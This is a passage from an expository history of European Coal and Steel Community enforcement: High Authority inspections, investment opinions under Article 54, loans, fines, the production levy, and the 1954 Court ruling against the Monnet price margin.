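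Roemer also criticised how the High Authority had written the decision. It required the company to produce papers that the inspectors had already seen, and it let them decide on the spot what else the company must show. The High Authority argued that the company's duty came directly from the treaty, and that the decision merely recorded a refusal so that penalties could follow. Roemer replied that the High Authority could ask informally, and that many firms would gladly answer. But to compel a firm, it first had to issue a decision specifying the documents, the period and any further information it wanted. Otherwise the firm would not know what to produce, and the Court would have nothing precise to review.

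The Court of Justice ruled in *Acciaieria E Tubificio di Brescia v. The High Authority* (1960) on 4 April 1960. According to the headnote, a firm that believed officials were exceeding their mission could ask the High Authority for a formal decision first. A manager could therefore lawfully put off an inspector until the decision arrived, and then challenge it. The headnote also says that a firm alleging a misuse of powers must specify the improper aim. It lists, but does not answer, the questions of whether the High Authority had to request information before it checked and whether it could inspect the parts of a mixed firm that lay outside the treaty. Advocate General Roemer's views on these two points are not evidence of what the Court decided, because an Advocate General's advice does not bind the judges.

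Later rules were more specific. The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 14-64 of 8 July 1964* (1964) specified which business books and accounting documents firms had to produce for price checks. Roemer had said that a general decision could replace separate orders to each firm for this purpose. The inspection power was more than thirty years old when a decision by the European Commission (1984), which by then exercised the coal and steel powers, defined what officials could do in all checks under the treaty. Their powers included entering premises, copying books and asking for oral explanations.

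### Silence, false figures and trade secrets

Article 47 gave the High Authority the power to request information, verify it and publish it. How useful each power was depended on what the firm was trying to do.

If a steelworks files no figures, the High Authority can issue a decision specifying what is missing, and fine the firm if it still refuses. A fine does not itself supply the figures, so the High Authority may also have to send inspectors to get them from the firm's books. Until it has them, it has nothing to publish about the firm, and the industry's totals are incomplete.

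Inspectors may not find the records they want. The management of Stahlwerke Röchling-Burbach, a German steel company, told European Commission officials that it had ordered the destruction of the books they wanted to see. It promised a written explanation but did not send one, even after a reminder in September 1976. In its *Commission Decision of 27 July 1977* (1977), the Commission concluded that the company might be keeping the books somewhere else and ordered it to submit them. Officials were to deliver the decision by hand at the Völklingen works immediately before they began their checks on 18 August, so the company would have no advance notice of the order, although it had known for nearly a year that the Commission was interested in the books.

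A steelworks could formally comply with a request for data by filing false figures. The High Authority could discover the lie only by checking, and publishing the figures would spread the error. The scrap scheme made such lies profitable, because a works that declared less scrap paid less into the fund, and the other firms had to cover the charge it escaped. Lagrange mentions "considerable fraud" in the scheme and several damages claims by steel producers, who accused the High Authority of supervising it badly.

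Checking a firm's figures could be slow. In October 1957, for example, the High Authority issued a decision against the owner of a steelworks called Acciaieria Ing. A. Leone over its scrap charges, but had to revoke it in July 1958 because the owner had died. It then sent a private auditing firm, Fiduciaire Suisse, to compare the works' scrap declarations with its books, which by then belonged to the company that had bought the works. The auditors reported that the declarations left out 3,338 tonnes of bought scrap, but the company disputed this.

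The High Authority could use private auditors even though the Meroni judgment had stopped it from handing discretionary powers to private bodies. In *Macchiorlati Dalmas and Figli SAS v High Authority of the ECSC* (1966), the Court of Justice held that the auditors only gathered information, which the High Authority then used on its own responsibility. A firm could not object to how the High Authority had chosen the auditors, but it could contest their results if it brought evidence that the results were wrong. This left firms with poor records in a weak position.

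A steelworks that fears its rivals will see its figures must still give them to the High Authority. Article 47 restricts disclosure to others but gives firms no right to withhold secrets from the High Authority itself. An inspection may worry the firm more than a questionnaire, since inspectors looking for one number will see many others. The firm's main protection is the limit on publication. The High Authority could publish the total output of many steelworks without revealing how much any one of them made, but if a total covered only two firms, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

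Prices were an exception to secrecy, because customers needed the published lists to check whether a seller was treating them worse than its list allowed. Rivals could read the lists too, and steelmakers used to cartels would have known how to use them to coordinate prices. Other secrets lost their protection only with age. The European Commission's *Opening to the public of documents and files from the historical archives* (2000) gave notice about opening files covered by professional or business secrecy under the Commission's thirty-year rule.

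### Checking declarations from outside the firm

In an ordinary month, the High Authority relied on what firms told it, because inspections were too slow to cover most of them. The visit to Brescia took three experts about two and a half weeks and was left unfinished. At that pace, one team working full time could inspect about twenty firms a year. Inspectors also checked a firm's declarations mainly against its own books, so they needed records made by someone else to catch a manager who had falsified both.

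Monnet had seen the same difficulty in the First World War, when he represented France on the Allied bodies that shared out food and ships. Each government brought its own statistics on what it needed. Kaiser quotes a British official who thought the French figures were probably "swollen". In March 1918 the British government asked its consulates to find out how people in France were living, and the consulates reported plenty of meat and no shortage of butter. The check was crude, but it used evidence that did not come from the French ministries.

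Invoiced prices were among the easiest figures to check from outside a coal or steel firm. The buyer had a copy of the invoice and paid through a bank, which is why the inspectors at Brescia wanted bank records. If a steelworks invoiced a customer for 100 dollars a tonne and the bank showed a payment of 95, the inspectors had found a discount or something else the firm had to explain. Bank records would not have shown them a rebate paid in cash. The inspectors also could not normally demand the buyer's copy of the invoice, because a car maker or a builder was not a firm under the treaty.

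A steelworks' output also showed up in the records of railways and power companies. Railways had records of the steel they carried, and an electric furnace uses a roughly predictable amount of power for each tonne it melts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a furnace needs about 600 kilowatt-hours a tonne and the works' monthly bill shows 1.2 million. If the furnace used nearly all of that power, it melted about 2,000 tonnes, and inspectors would have reason to visit if the works had declared only 1,400. The estimate is rough because old furnaces waste power and a rolling mill on the same meter uses some of it, but the works could not have changed the power company's figures by rewriting its own ledger. The High Authority had no general power over railways or power companies, so it had to get these records from the steelworks' own files or with help from national officials.

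Costs were much harder to check. An inspector could confirm a coal bill with the mine that had sent it, but no outsider had a record of how a company divided its managers' salaries or the interest on its loans between steel and engineering. At Brescia, the results of that division appeared together in the profit and loss account that the managers refused to show.

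## Opinions on investment plans

Unlike its invoices, a steelworks' investment plans show how much steel it will be able to make in future. A large mill takes years to build and may run for decades, so a surplus of mills is hard to undo by the time it lowers prices. Article 54 of the treaty let the High Authority study investment plans before firms spent the money. It could give an opinion on any plan but could not forbid a firm to build a mill. In one situation, its opinion legally limited how the firm could pay for the project.

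The drafters do not seem to have wanted more. In talks on the draft treaty, French negotiators assured British officials that the article was not meant to hold down any country's capacity. They wanted to check only expansion that aimed at national self-sufficiency and would later need protection from foreign competitors. The High Authority brought the article into operation on 1 October 1953, after collecting information on the firms' equipment and plans.

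### From a plan to an opinion

Before giving an opinion, the High Authority had to obtain the firm's investment plan. Under the text at CVCE, it could demand the plan from one company or issue a general decision telling all firms what kinds and sizes of project they had to declare. Both relied on its general power to demand data.

The High Authority then judged the plan against its general objectives, which were long-term forecasts of how much coal and steel the Community would need and what firms would need to produce it. For the steel objectives that it sent to the Consultative Committee in January 1962, it consulted nearly 300 people, including producers, steel users, trade unionists and civil servants. Its staff divided each country's steel users into twenty sectors and studied each one, while groups of experts worked on home demand, exports, techniques and raw materials, and labour.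 An opinion on a single mill therefore rested partly on a guess about how much steel other industries would buy several years later.

Before giving an opinion, the High Authority had to let the interested parties present their views, and the opinion had to include reasons. It was required to give an opinion on a plan only if the firm asked for one. A firm might ask in the hope that approval would help it find a lender. The High Authority also had to keep the Consultative Committee informed of its general approach.

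The High Authority sent its opinion to the firm and to the government concerned, and had to publish a list of the opinions it had issued. The treaty did not require it to publish the opinions themselves, so a rival or a bank could learn that it had examined a plan without necessarily learning its view. Sending the opinion to the government mattered more, because governments controlled much of the credit for steel. A finance ministry that received an adverse opinion could refuse the firm a loan or lend anyway to protect jobs.

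### What firms had to declare

Firms first declared their projects under a general decision of July 1955, which the High Authority amended a year later. The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 22/66 of 16 November 1966 on information to be furnished* (1966) replaced both texts from January 1967. It kept the duty to declare new plant because the High Authority had found its scope satisfactory, so the threshold for new plant presumably dates from the 1950s. The amounts are in units of account, each then worth one US dollar.

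| What the firm planned or did | When it had to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New plant | Cost above 500,000 | Three months before the first contracts with suppliers |
| Replacement or conversion | Cost above 1,000,000 | Three months before the first contracts with suppliers |
| Steel furnaces and converters | Any cost | Three months before the first contracts with suppliers |
| Closing plant | Replacement value of at least 1,000,000, or any steel furnace or converter | Three months before the plant stopped |
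| Completing a declared programme | Always | Three months after the plant started or stopped |

If the firm did the building work itself, the deadline was three months before the work started. Smaller closures also counted if they appreciably changed the structure of the firm's production or could greatly affect its workforce.

A company could not avoid the threshold by splitting its project. If two stages of a plant cost 400,000 each and neither was technically useful without the other, the company had to declare a single project of 800,000. The declaration had to describe the plant and state its approximate cost, purpose, construction time, expected output, raw material supply and effect on jobs. The High Authority could ask for more information, "particularly as regards financing". It needed the financial details to find out whether a plan depended on forbidden aid.

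Plans also changed while firms were carrying them out. The 1966 decision required a new declaration if a change delayed the project by at least a year, doubled or halved its cost, or altered the planned capacity by 20 percent or more. The High Authority explained that it could not give a well-founded opinion on new plans without knowing what had become of the old ones. It also required firms to declare closures, because new techniques were leading them to shut plants before the plants had worn out. An annual survey covered projects too small to declare and those that firms were still considering.

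The duty to report continued for decades after the High Authority ended. The European Commission's *Commission Decision No 3010/91/ECSC of 15 October 1991 on the information* (1991) required steel firms to declare investment and disinvestment, again so that the Commission could form an opinion on their programmes.

### Advice, a ban on outside money, and a licence

An adverse opinion could have one of two very different legal effects. Most objections, for instance that the Community would have too many rolling mills or too little scrap for another furnace, led to an ordinary opinion, and the firm could disagree with it and build anyway.

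An adverse opinion had the force of a decision only if the High Authority found that paying for the project or running the finished plant would require subsidies, assistance, protection or discrimination contrary to the treaty. The firm could then use only its own funds for the project. If it used other money, the High Authority could fine it up to that amount.

Licensing would have been a third kind of power, which the High Authority did not have. Under a licensing system, nobody may build without permission, and a refusal stops the project whoever pays for it. Firms had to declare large projects to the High Authority three months in advance, but the 1966 decision did not oblige them to wait for an opinion before signing contracts.

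Suppose a rolling mill costs 100. One company has 40 of its own and plans to borrow 60, while a second has the full 100.

| What the High Authority does | Company with 40 of its own | Company with 100 of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an ordinary adverse opinion | May borrow 60 and build | May build |
| Finds that the plan needs forbidden aid | May spend its 40 but not the borrowed 60 | May build |
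| Refuses a licence (a power it never had) | May not build | May not build |

If the first company ignores a binding opinion and spends the borrowed 60, the largest possible fine is 60. It still owes the bank 60, so the mill costs it 160 before interest. If it stops after spending 25 of the loan, the maximum fine falls to 25. Article 54 did not provide for demolishing the mill, so a company that expected very large profits or a small fine might have thought the risk worth taking.

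The second company can build its mill even if the High Authority has found that the mill could not run without a subsidy. The ban applied only to outside money, which this company does not need. It may still regret the decision, because a mill that needs a subsidy will lose money unless a government breaks the treaty by paying one.

This made the power weakest against rich firms. A company with 100 in the bank and plans for two mills costing 100 each could spend its own money on the mill that the High Authority had objected to and borrow for the other. The binding opinion would change only how each mill was funded. A smaller company that needed a loan for its only project could not do this. Article 54 also did not define "own funds", so it was unclear whether a subsidiary could count money given by its parent company.

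### The case of the Saar tube works

The Société des Usines à Tubes de la Sarre, a tube maker in the Saar, tried to challenge an adverse opinion on its investment programme. The High Authority had written two letters about the programme, on 19 December 1956 and 27 February 1957, and the company sued over each, in Cases 1/57 and 14/57. The headings of the European Court of Justice's *Usines à Tubes de la Sarre v High Authority* (1957) show that the parties disputed whether either letter contained proper reasons, and that the company claimed the second came too late.

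The judges gave their ruling on 10 December 1957. They had to decide whether each letter was an opinion under Article 54, and whether a firm could ask the Court to annul such an opinion. They ruled against the company on the second question. The request for annulment was inadmissible because an opinion was not a decision, according to the case report *Société des Usines à Tubes de la Sarre v. The High Authority* (1966).

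The report also lists reasons as a "constitutive element" of an opinion. If so, a letter without reasons does not legally exist as an opinion, whereas a decision with some other procedural fault remains valid until the Court annuls it. A company that received a letter without reasons had no act to challenge, but there was also no valid opinion against its plan. It could insist on a proper opinion, since the High Authority had to give one on request.

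Article 54 set no deadline for the High Authority's reply, so the complaint about lateness raised the question of whether the principles of sound administration required one, and whether missing it would change the legal nature of the opinion. Delay could be costly for a company waiting to order machines. But the company was free to build before it received an opinion, so a late one did not take away any legal right.

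The argument that an opinion might be a disguised decision is harder to dismiss. Suppose the company with 40 of its own takes an ordinary adverse opinion to its bank, and the bank refuses to lend the other 60. In practice, the company is in the same position as if the High Authority had formally banned outside money. It could have sued over a formal ban, because that opinion would have had the force of a decision. But here the bank made the choice, so no court would examine the High Authority's reasoning. The Court's approach makes sense in law, because the company remained free to look for another lender, but it left firms with the least protection where the High Authority worked by influence.

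### Loans and guarantees

Under Article 54, the High Authority could also lend to coal and steel firms or guarantee their loans from others, which meant promising to repay the lender if the firm did not. It could do this without the Council's consent, but it needed the Council's unanimous consent to finance other works that would directly help the two industries raise output, cut costs or sell their products.

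The High Authority borrowed on capital markets and lent the proceeds to firms. If the firms' repayments fell short of what it owed, it could cover the gap from the levy on coal and steel production. This gave its lenders some security that an ordinary steel company could not offer. It could add a small margin to its loan terms to build up a reserve, but it could use the reserve only to reduce the need for the levy, not to make further loans. It could not carry out banking operations itself, so it worked through banks.

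Governments could restrict this lending. When the High Authority borrowed in a member state, it had to follow the rules of that country's capital market. It could ask a government to guarantee its borrowing, but the government could refuse. A country with exchange controls did not have to let loan money cross its borders unless it had explicitly agreed to. States did have to allow the free transfer of money from the levy and fines.

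By the end of 1961 the High Authority had granted loans of 313.2 million units of account from money raised in the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and elsewhere. Coal mining received 43 percent, steel 31 percent, workers' housing 16 percent and iron ore 7 percent. More than half of the total went to Germany. The High Authority had also given guarantees of 10.7 million and agreed in principle to another 25 million.

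The High Authority's third way to increase credit was to deposit its own funds with banks on terms that let them make medium-term loans to coal and steel firms. At the end of 1961 these loans stood at 85.3 million. The banks bore the risk, so they had to make sure each firm could repay.

Access to this money gave firms a reason to care about the High Authority's views. According to the *Financial Report for the year 1956*, shortages of labour and long-term capital were increasingly holding back growth in the six countries. Article 54 did not make a favourable opinion a condition of a loan, but the same nine people decided on both, and they would have had trouble explaining why they were financing a mill they had just advised against. A commercial bank could disagree with an opinion, but a warning that a furnace would lack scrap or a mill would lack customers bore directly on whether the borrower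 could repay.

A firm that accepted a High Authority loan took on duties that an opinion could not impose. The loan contract set deadlines for completing the project, and the High Authority's staff and its agent banks monitored the work. By mid-1961, firms had met their deadlines for completing projects that the High Authority had supported with 144 million units of account.

Lending also drew political attention. After a steel producer at Ilsede-Peine, near the border with East Germany, received a credit from a loan of 50 million Swiss francs, an Assembly committee considered the conditions for investment in the whole border region. Its members visited the area in January 1957. A cheap loan to one steelworks might look to its competitors much like the government aid that the treaty forbade, whereas an adverse opinion did not harm other firms.

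### Whether opinions changed what firms built

The High Authority believed this system worked. In its 1963 introduction to a study of the Community's first ten years, it credited its opinions and loans with helping mines find a use for low-grade coal in power stations built nearby, restoring the balance between pig iron and scrap, and reducing the danger of excess capacity in some sectors.

The change in the use of scrap is the most plausible of these effects, but the influence of the opinions is hard to separate from the other things that encouraged it. The High Authority also charged steelworks extra if they increased their use of scrap. In 1961 its long-term loans to steelmakers went towards pig-iron capacity and oxygen steelmaking, which uses mostly pig iron. Steelmakers' declarations showed that they intended to adopt the oxygen process quickly and on a large scale, and many would presumably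 have done so because it cost less. A firm that dropped a scrap-fed furnace after an adverse opinion may therefore have been responding to the scrap charge, the new technology or its bank.

The effect on total capacity is more doubtful. In its 1962 steel objectives, the High Authority calculated from firms' intentions that they would be able to make 99 million tonnes of crude steel in 1965. It expected the Community to need 89 million tonnes for home use and exports in an average year, which would leave about a tenth of the capacity idle. It presented this as evidence that firms could meet demand. That was reasonable, since steelworks need some spare capacity for a boom, but it was hard to tell a useful reserve from the start of a glut.

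Even a correct warning about total capacity gave each firm little reason to cancel its own project. If ten companies each planned a mill and the Community needed only eight, each could hope that two others would withdraw. A firm that followed the High Authority's advice would lose sales to a rival that ignored it. The firms also could not agree among themselves which mills to drop, because Article 65 prohibited agreements to restrict investment. The High Authority could only try to persuade firms to withdraw, while a licensing body could have refused two of the ten mills.

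Governments had far more money to offer than the High Authority. Alter and Steinberg describe low-interest, state-guaranteed loans to French steelmakers, tax credits and favourable credit in Germany, and heavy public investment in Italy. In 1967 the West German government rescued one troubled company, Krupp, with a loan of 400 million marks, then worth 100 million dollars. The High Authority had lent slightly less than that, 95.7 million dollars, to the entire steel industry up to the end of 1961.

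On paper, Article 54 let the High Authority act against this kind of support. It could have found that a project depended on forbidden aid and barred the firm from using the state's money, without first winning a case against the government. That would have meant telling national steel companies to turn down cheap credit from their own finance ministries. Alter and Steinberg find that governments often aided their firms in breach of the treaty and blocked the High Authority's efforts to remove trade barriers, so the Authority had reason to expect a serious conflict.

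Italy's steel industry gives a different reason for caution, which is that a forecast of permanent dependence on protection could easily have been wrong. The industry was among the least competitive in Europe in the early 1950s, and it grew behind tariffs and with public money, some of which the treaty allowed for a five-year transition period. An adviser judging its plans in 1953 might well have concluded that the new works could never survive without protection. But output rose from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to 12.7 million in 1965. By 1966, according to figures that Alter and Steinberg cite, Italian firms needed 10 hours of labour to make a tonne of steel, against 12.7 in Germany and 16.4 in France. Hours of labour are only part of the cost of steel, and the figures do not prove that the subsidies were worthwhile.

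France had the opposite problem. Its firms were unwilling to close outdated plants, and its government helped to keep those plants open. Article 54 was of little use there because it let the High Authority give opinions on firms' programmes but not order closures. From 1967 firms had to report planned closures, but they did not have to declare an old mill that stayed open, except in the annual survey, even though it still added to the Community's capacity.

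The large surplus of steelmaking capacity in the 1970s therefore counts against the claim that the High Authority's opinions controlled how much the industry built. The opinions may still have had a smaller influence on the choice of furnaces and raw materials, or on projects that needed the High Authority's money. The surplus also does not show that the High Authority read the plans carelessly, since nearly everyone had expected demand to keep growing. After the High Authority merged into the Commission, a committee of the European Parliament listed avoiding structural surplus capacity among the aims of steel policy and argued that an active policy would need Community finance.

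## Fines and forced payment

A steelworks could ignore an ordinary opinion on its investment plans without penalty, but the High Authority could usually fine it for ignoring a decision. For some breaches, the High Authority could also impose a daily penalty payment until the firm complied. The treaty set a separate maximum for each kind of breach and let the High Authority set the amount within that limit.

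### The ceilings

The table gives the maximums in the 1951 text at CVCE. It leaves out the fine for breaking a binding opinion on investment.

| Breach | Largest fine | Largest daily penalty payment | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding data or knowingly giving false data | 1% of annual turnover | 5% of average daily turnover | 47 |
| Producing more than a crisis quota allowed | Value of the excess production | None | 58 |
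| Failing to make or deliver goods prescribed in a shortage, or diverting them | Twice the value of the goods | None | 59 |
| Breaking the price rules | Twice the value of the irregular sales, or four times for a second offence | None | 64 |
| Joining a forbidden cartel | Twice the turnover on the products concerned | Within the same limit | 65 |
| Joining a cartel to restrict production, technical development or investment | Up to 10% of annual turnover | Up to 20% of daily turnover | 65 |
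| Withholding information about a merger | 3% of the value of the assets | None | 66 |
| Merging without permission, or seeking permission with false information | 10% of the value of the assets | 0.1% of the value of the assets, for ignoring an order to undo the merger | 66 |
| Taking part in an unlawful merger as a coal or steel firm | 15% of the value of the assets | As above | 66 |
| Ignoring a recommendation on wages | Twice the labour costs wrongly saved | Within the same limit | 68 |

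Where a ceiling depended on turnover, Article 82 counted only the firm's sales of coal and steel. A company with a turnover of 500 million, 200 million from coal and steel and the rest from engineering, could be fined at most 1 percent of 200 million, or 2 million, for withholding data. It could also face a daily penalty payment of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover in coal and steel. That turnover is about 548,000, so the payment could reach about 27,400 a day. A full year of refusal at that rate would add 10 million. If the treaty had counted the engineering business too, the fine could have reached 5 million and the daily payment about 68,500.

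Article 82 stopped the High Authority from basing a penalty on business it had no power to regulate. It also made large mixed companies hard to deter. A group with the same turnover of 500 million but only 5 million in steel would risk a fine of at most 50,000 and about 685 a day, amounts its managers might hardly notice.

Because the ceilings differ, a company could also pay less for withholding evidence than for the offence it would reveal. Suppose the first company has secretly sold 20 million worth of steel below its published prices. Its invoices would expose it to a fine of up to 40 million. Refusing to show them would cost at most 2 million at once and 10 million for each year of delay, so the penalties for refusing would take almost four years to reach 40 million. The company would be betting that inspectors could not find the evidence elsewhere in the meantime.

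The treaty made it more expensive to conceal an unauthorised merger for long. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the assets' value for the first twelve months, then rose by one twenty-fourth of that amount for each further month until the High Authority established the breach. On assets worth 240 million, the maximum would start at 24 million, rise by 1 million a month from the second year and reach 48 million after three years. If the High Authority would have allowed the merger anyway, the parties could pay the fine and keep what they had bought.

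The High Authority also had remedies against an unlawful merger that it lacked for other breaches, such as a steel company's refusal to hand over its invoices. If the owners refused to separate the merged companies, it could suspend the rights attached to the assets, get a court to appoint an administrator, or organise a forced sale.

These are maximums, and actual fines could be far lower. In a case from the later steel crisis, the Court of Justice recorded that the Commission had fined a firm only a tenth of the amount by which the firm had undercut the required prices. The treaty allowed a fine of up to twice the full value of the sales.

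### From the hearing to collection

Article 36 required the High Authority to give a firm a hearing before imposing a fine or a daily penalty payment, and an early case tested how little could count as a hearing. The High Authority sent a registered letter to Acciaierie Laminatoi Magliano Alpi (ALMA), an Italian steel company. The envelope misspelt the company's name and address, and the company did not present its case, according to the abstract of the Court of Justice's *Acciarierie Laminatoi Magliano Alpi (A.L.M.A.) v. The High Authority* (1957).

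The judges held that such a letter took effect once the postman delivered it to an employee at the company's registered office (case summary, *Acciaierie Laminatoi Magliano Alpi v High Authority* (1957)). From then on the letter was under the company's control, whether or not a manager opened it. The rule stopped firms from delaying a fine by leaving their post unread, but it also made the company bear the risk that a clerk would be careless with the letter.

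If the High Authority went ahead with the fine, the firm could appeal. The Court had much wider powers in such an appeal than in an ordinary challenge to a decision. It could examine the facts as well as the law and decide whether the amount was right. In ALMA's case it held that it could reduce an excessive fine even if the company had not formally asked for a reduction.

A firm could also raise legal arguments in court that it had not made at the hearing. The judges confirmed this in *Acciaiere Ferriere E Fonderie Di Modena v ECSC High Authority* (1962), a case about another Italian steelmaker, reasoning that the hearing was purely preliminary. A small company could therefore answer the High Authority's letter without a lawyer and leave the difficult arguments until it knew whether it had to pay.

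Article 36 expressly allowed a firm challenging a fine to argue that the rule it had broken was unlawful. In Meroni, the Court of Justice recognised the same right for firms challenging other individual decisions. A company that broke a pricing rule in order to contest it would still have to pay the fine if the rule turned out to be lawful.

Conduct that violated the treaty might also break national law. If a government was prosecuting a firm for such conduct, Article 90 required it to tell the High Authority, which could suspend its own case. If it did, it had to take the national outcome into account when it decided on a penalty, though the firm could still be punished twice for the same act.

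An appeal did not by itself postpone payment. If a French steelworks refused to pay a fine, the High Authority could first withhold any money it owed the company, up to the amount of the fine. If that was not enough, it could turn to the French government, which had to designate a minister to handle such decisions. The minister confirmed that the decision was genuine, and the decision received the writ of execution that France used for enforceable claims. The High Authority could then collect the money through ordinary French legal procedures.

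Neither the minister nor a French judge could review whether the fine was fair. Lagrange describes fines and levies as "self-executing decisions" that national judges had no power to consider. Under Article 92, only the Court of Justice could suspend enforcement, so a company could not legally use allies in its national government to reopen the case.

The fine legally bound the steel firm directly, but collecting it required the minister's signature, which the government was obliged to provide. If the minister did not sign, the treaty did not let the High Authority issue the writ itself. It could start proceedings against his government for failing in its duties, but penalties against the state required a two-thirds majority in the Council.

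Article 92 also applied only to orders to pay. A national court officer could not use it to open a firm's safe and get its invoices, or to stop the firm from giving discounts. For most breaches, the High Authority had to impose a payment and then collect it. Daily penalty payments kept rising until the firm complied, but the treaty did not provide them for breaches of the price rules or production quotas. For those breaches, the High Authority could fine a firm for what it had already done and, for prices, threaten to double the maximum fine if the firm broke the rules again.

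### The levy on production

The High Authority could also charge firms directly through a levy on coal and steel production, even if they had broken no rules. If a type of steel had an average value of 100 dollars a tonne and the rate was at its normal limit of 1 percent, a works that made 200,000 tonnes of it would owe 200,000 dollars.

Because the calculation used an average value, the works would owe the same amount if it had sold its steel for 90 dollars a tonne. A firm therefore could not reduce its levy by giving secret discounts, though it could by understating its tonnage. The High Authority also had to avoid, as far as possible, taxing the same value twice. This was a risk because the price of one firm's steel included the value of coal bought from another.

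The levy could pay for the Community's administration, aid to workers who had lost their jobs, technical research, and any shortfall on the High Authority's loans. Governments had little opportunity to cut off this income. The presidents of the High Authority, the Court, the Assembly and the Council formed a commission that approved the administrative budget, and its approval both authorised and obliged the High Authority to collect the money. A government that disliked a decision could not withhold the levy in response, because firms paid it directly to the High Authority.

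Firms that paid the levy late faced a surcharge of up to 5 percent for each quarter of delay. At the maximum rate, without compounding, a debt of 100,000 would grow to 140,000 after two years. Like a fine, the levy was a financial obligation that the High Authority could enforce through the national procedures of Article 92.

Collection could nevertheless take years. In November 1962 the High Authority ordered an Italian company, Macchiorlati Dalmas, to pay 7 million lire, then worth about 11,000 dollars. The sum covered unpaid levy from January 1953 to December 1960 and surcharges for late payment, according to Advocate General Roemer's (1963) *Opinion of Mr Roemer — Case 1/63 Macchiorlati Dalmas v High Authority*. The oldest part of the debt was almost ten years old, and the company went to court over it. Because the sum was small, the delay was less worrying for the Community's finances.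 A small administration might have let such a debt run because an inspection and a lawsuit could easily cost more than they would recover.

### Price lists and the Monnet margin

A firm that owed the levy could at most delay paying it, while other firms paid. The price rules were harder to enforce, because within months of their introduction a large part of the steel industry was breaking them at the same time.

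The pricing rules came into force with the common market for steel in May 1953. Each steelmaker had to publish its basic prices, extra charges, place of delivery, dealers' discounts and terms of payment, and send the list to the High Authority at least five days before using it. The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 30-53* (1953) prohibited sellers from charging more or less than their published terms. The main exception, called alignment, let a firm match a competitor's list.

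A steelmaker could cut its prices without breaking these rules by publishing a lower list and waiting five days. But as Lagrange (1954) recounted in *Opinion of Mr Lagrange — Case 1/54 France v High Authority*, actual prices soon fell considerably below the published ones, and firms did not issue new lists. He offered two explanations. The producers in each country had clearly agreed their list prices among themselves, after years in which governments had helped to set prices. There was also a recession, and producers probably feared that prices would fall faster if everyone could see them falling. Some French firms had published prices above those in force at the time.

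The High Authority could have fined the firms for departing from their price lists, and it could also have pursued the agreements behind the lists as cartels, but for eight months it did neither. According to Alter and Steinberg, it admitted in a 1954 report that breaking the price rules was more the norm than the exception.

On 7 January 1954 the High Authority instead changed the rules in three decisions. The first allowed a seller to depart from its price list if it treated all comparable buyers alike, or if the list did not cover the transaction. The second required a new list only when a firm's actual prices differed from its published ones by more than 2.5 percent on average over the previous 60 days. This allowance became known as the Monnet margin, after the High Authority's president. The second decision also cut the waiting period for a new list from five days to one. The third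 required firms to report their average, smallest and largest deviations to the High Authority twice a month.

The 2.5 percent limit applied to the average price for a category of products, so individual discounts could be much larger. Suppose a works has a list price of 100. It sells 800 tonnes at that price in the first seven weeks, then 200 tonnes at 90 in the last days of the period. Its average price is 98, which is 2 percent below the list price, so it does not have to publish anything new. The last customers paid 10 percent less than the list price, and no other buyer could have learned this from the list.

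The French and Italian governments challenged all three decisions, as did two associations of Italian steelmakers. (Alter and Steinberg describe the challengers as French and Italian steel producers, but Lagrange's opinion names no French producer.) The challengers asked the Court to hold the High Authority to a stricter rule than the High Authority wanted to apply.

The French government argued that the treaty required published prices as the means of preventing discrimination, and that the High Authority could not replace them with confidential reports to itself. If prices could change continuously, it said, two sales would be comparable only if they took place at the same moment, and the ban on discrimination would lose its meaning. Alignment would also stop working. If a competitor listed its steel at 100 but sold it at 98, a firm allowed only to match the published price could go no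 lower than 100, and would lose the order without knowing why. The government also accused the High Authority of misusing its powers by making rules to move the general level of prices, when the proper purpose of such rules was to make firms keep to their price lists.

The High Authority relied on the wording of Article 60, which required firms to publish their prices "to the extent and in the manner" that the High Authority prescribed. It took "to the extent" to mean that it could require less publication when less was enough, and that some price lists could therefore lawfully remain unpublished. Lagrange called the problem "extremely difficult" and found the wording inconclusive. A price list might seem public by its nature, but the treaty would then have little need to provide that such lists "must be made public".

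On 21 December 1954 the Court ruled against the margin. According to the summary *France v ECSC High Authority* (1954), it held that the duty to publish prices allowed no exception and that firms had to publish a price list before making any sale under it. But it did not accept all of the French government's arguments. It held that discrimination still had a meaning even though the High Authority had not defined precisely which transactions were comparable, since comparability depended on the state of the market. It also held that a breach of the publication rules was not automatically one of the unfair or discriminatory practices that the treaty banned.

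Alter and Steinberg cite two early scholars of the Community who drew opposite conclusions from the episode. The political scientist Ernst Haas thought the margin showed that the High Authority could be flexible. William Diebold, who published a study of the Community in 1959, thought the High Authority could not make firms follow its rules.

Haas's view has some merit. Because the producers had agreed their list prices, strict enforcement during the recession could have meant fining a steelworks for selling below a cartel's price. Under the old system, the High Authority had price lists that everyone knew to be false. The new rules allowed prices to fall and still gave it regular information about them.

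Diebold's view fits the order of events better. The High Authority relaxed the rule only after firms had been breaking it for months without punishment. It could have fined some of them for failing to publish their lower prices, and such fines would not have kept any price high. But large fines against every firm were hardly realistic. If every sale had been irregular, the maximum fines would have totaled twice the industry's sales, and each company had a right to a separate hearing and a full appeal. The threat of such a fine can deter one firm that breaks a rule the others keep, but not a whole industry that knows the High Authority cannot fine every firm that much.

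### Fines for price offences after 1954

The High Authority later fined individual firms over their prices. ALMA's offence concerned the rules on publishing price lists and sending them to the High Authority. The parties disputed whether Article 64, which set heavy fines for irregular sales, covered such offences.

The Court held that it did. The High Authority could require firms to send in their lists as part of the price rules, which took precedence here over its general power to demand data under Article 47. This could greatly increase the fine. For the company described earlier, with 200 million in coal and steel sales, the maximum fine for a data offence would be 2 million. Under Article 64, irregular sales of only 10 million would be enough for a fine of 20 million.

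Two years later the Court of Justice heard an appeal from Macchiorlati Dalmas, the company that was also behind with its levy. *Macchiorlatti Dalmas e Figli v. The High Authority* (1959) concerned both the duty to publish prices and the ban on discrimination. The judges considered whether the company had committed the breach and, separately, what should count in fixing the fine. The treaty set a maximum fine for price offences but no minimum or scale, so the High Authority had to decide for itself how much worse one hidden discount was than another.

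The Court of Justice's *Case 16/61 Modena v High Authority* (1962) examined four charges of such discounting against the Modena steelmaker. The High Authority accused the company of giving reductions to a buyer called Sidercomit, allowing reductions on payments by bills of exchange (written promises to pay at a later date), waiving transport costs, and granting an allowance to another customer, Orsi. Only the first and last were plainly price cuts for particular customers. The other two were reductions given through the terms of payment and delivery, which is why price lists had to include those terms. The ECSC High Authority had already warned sellers in 1953 not to evade their lists by giving customers longer to pay without raising the price.

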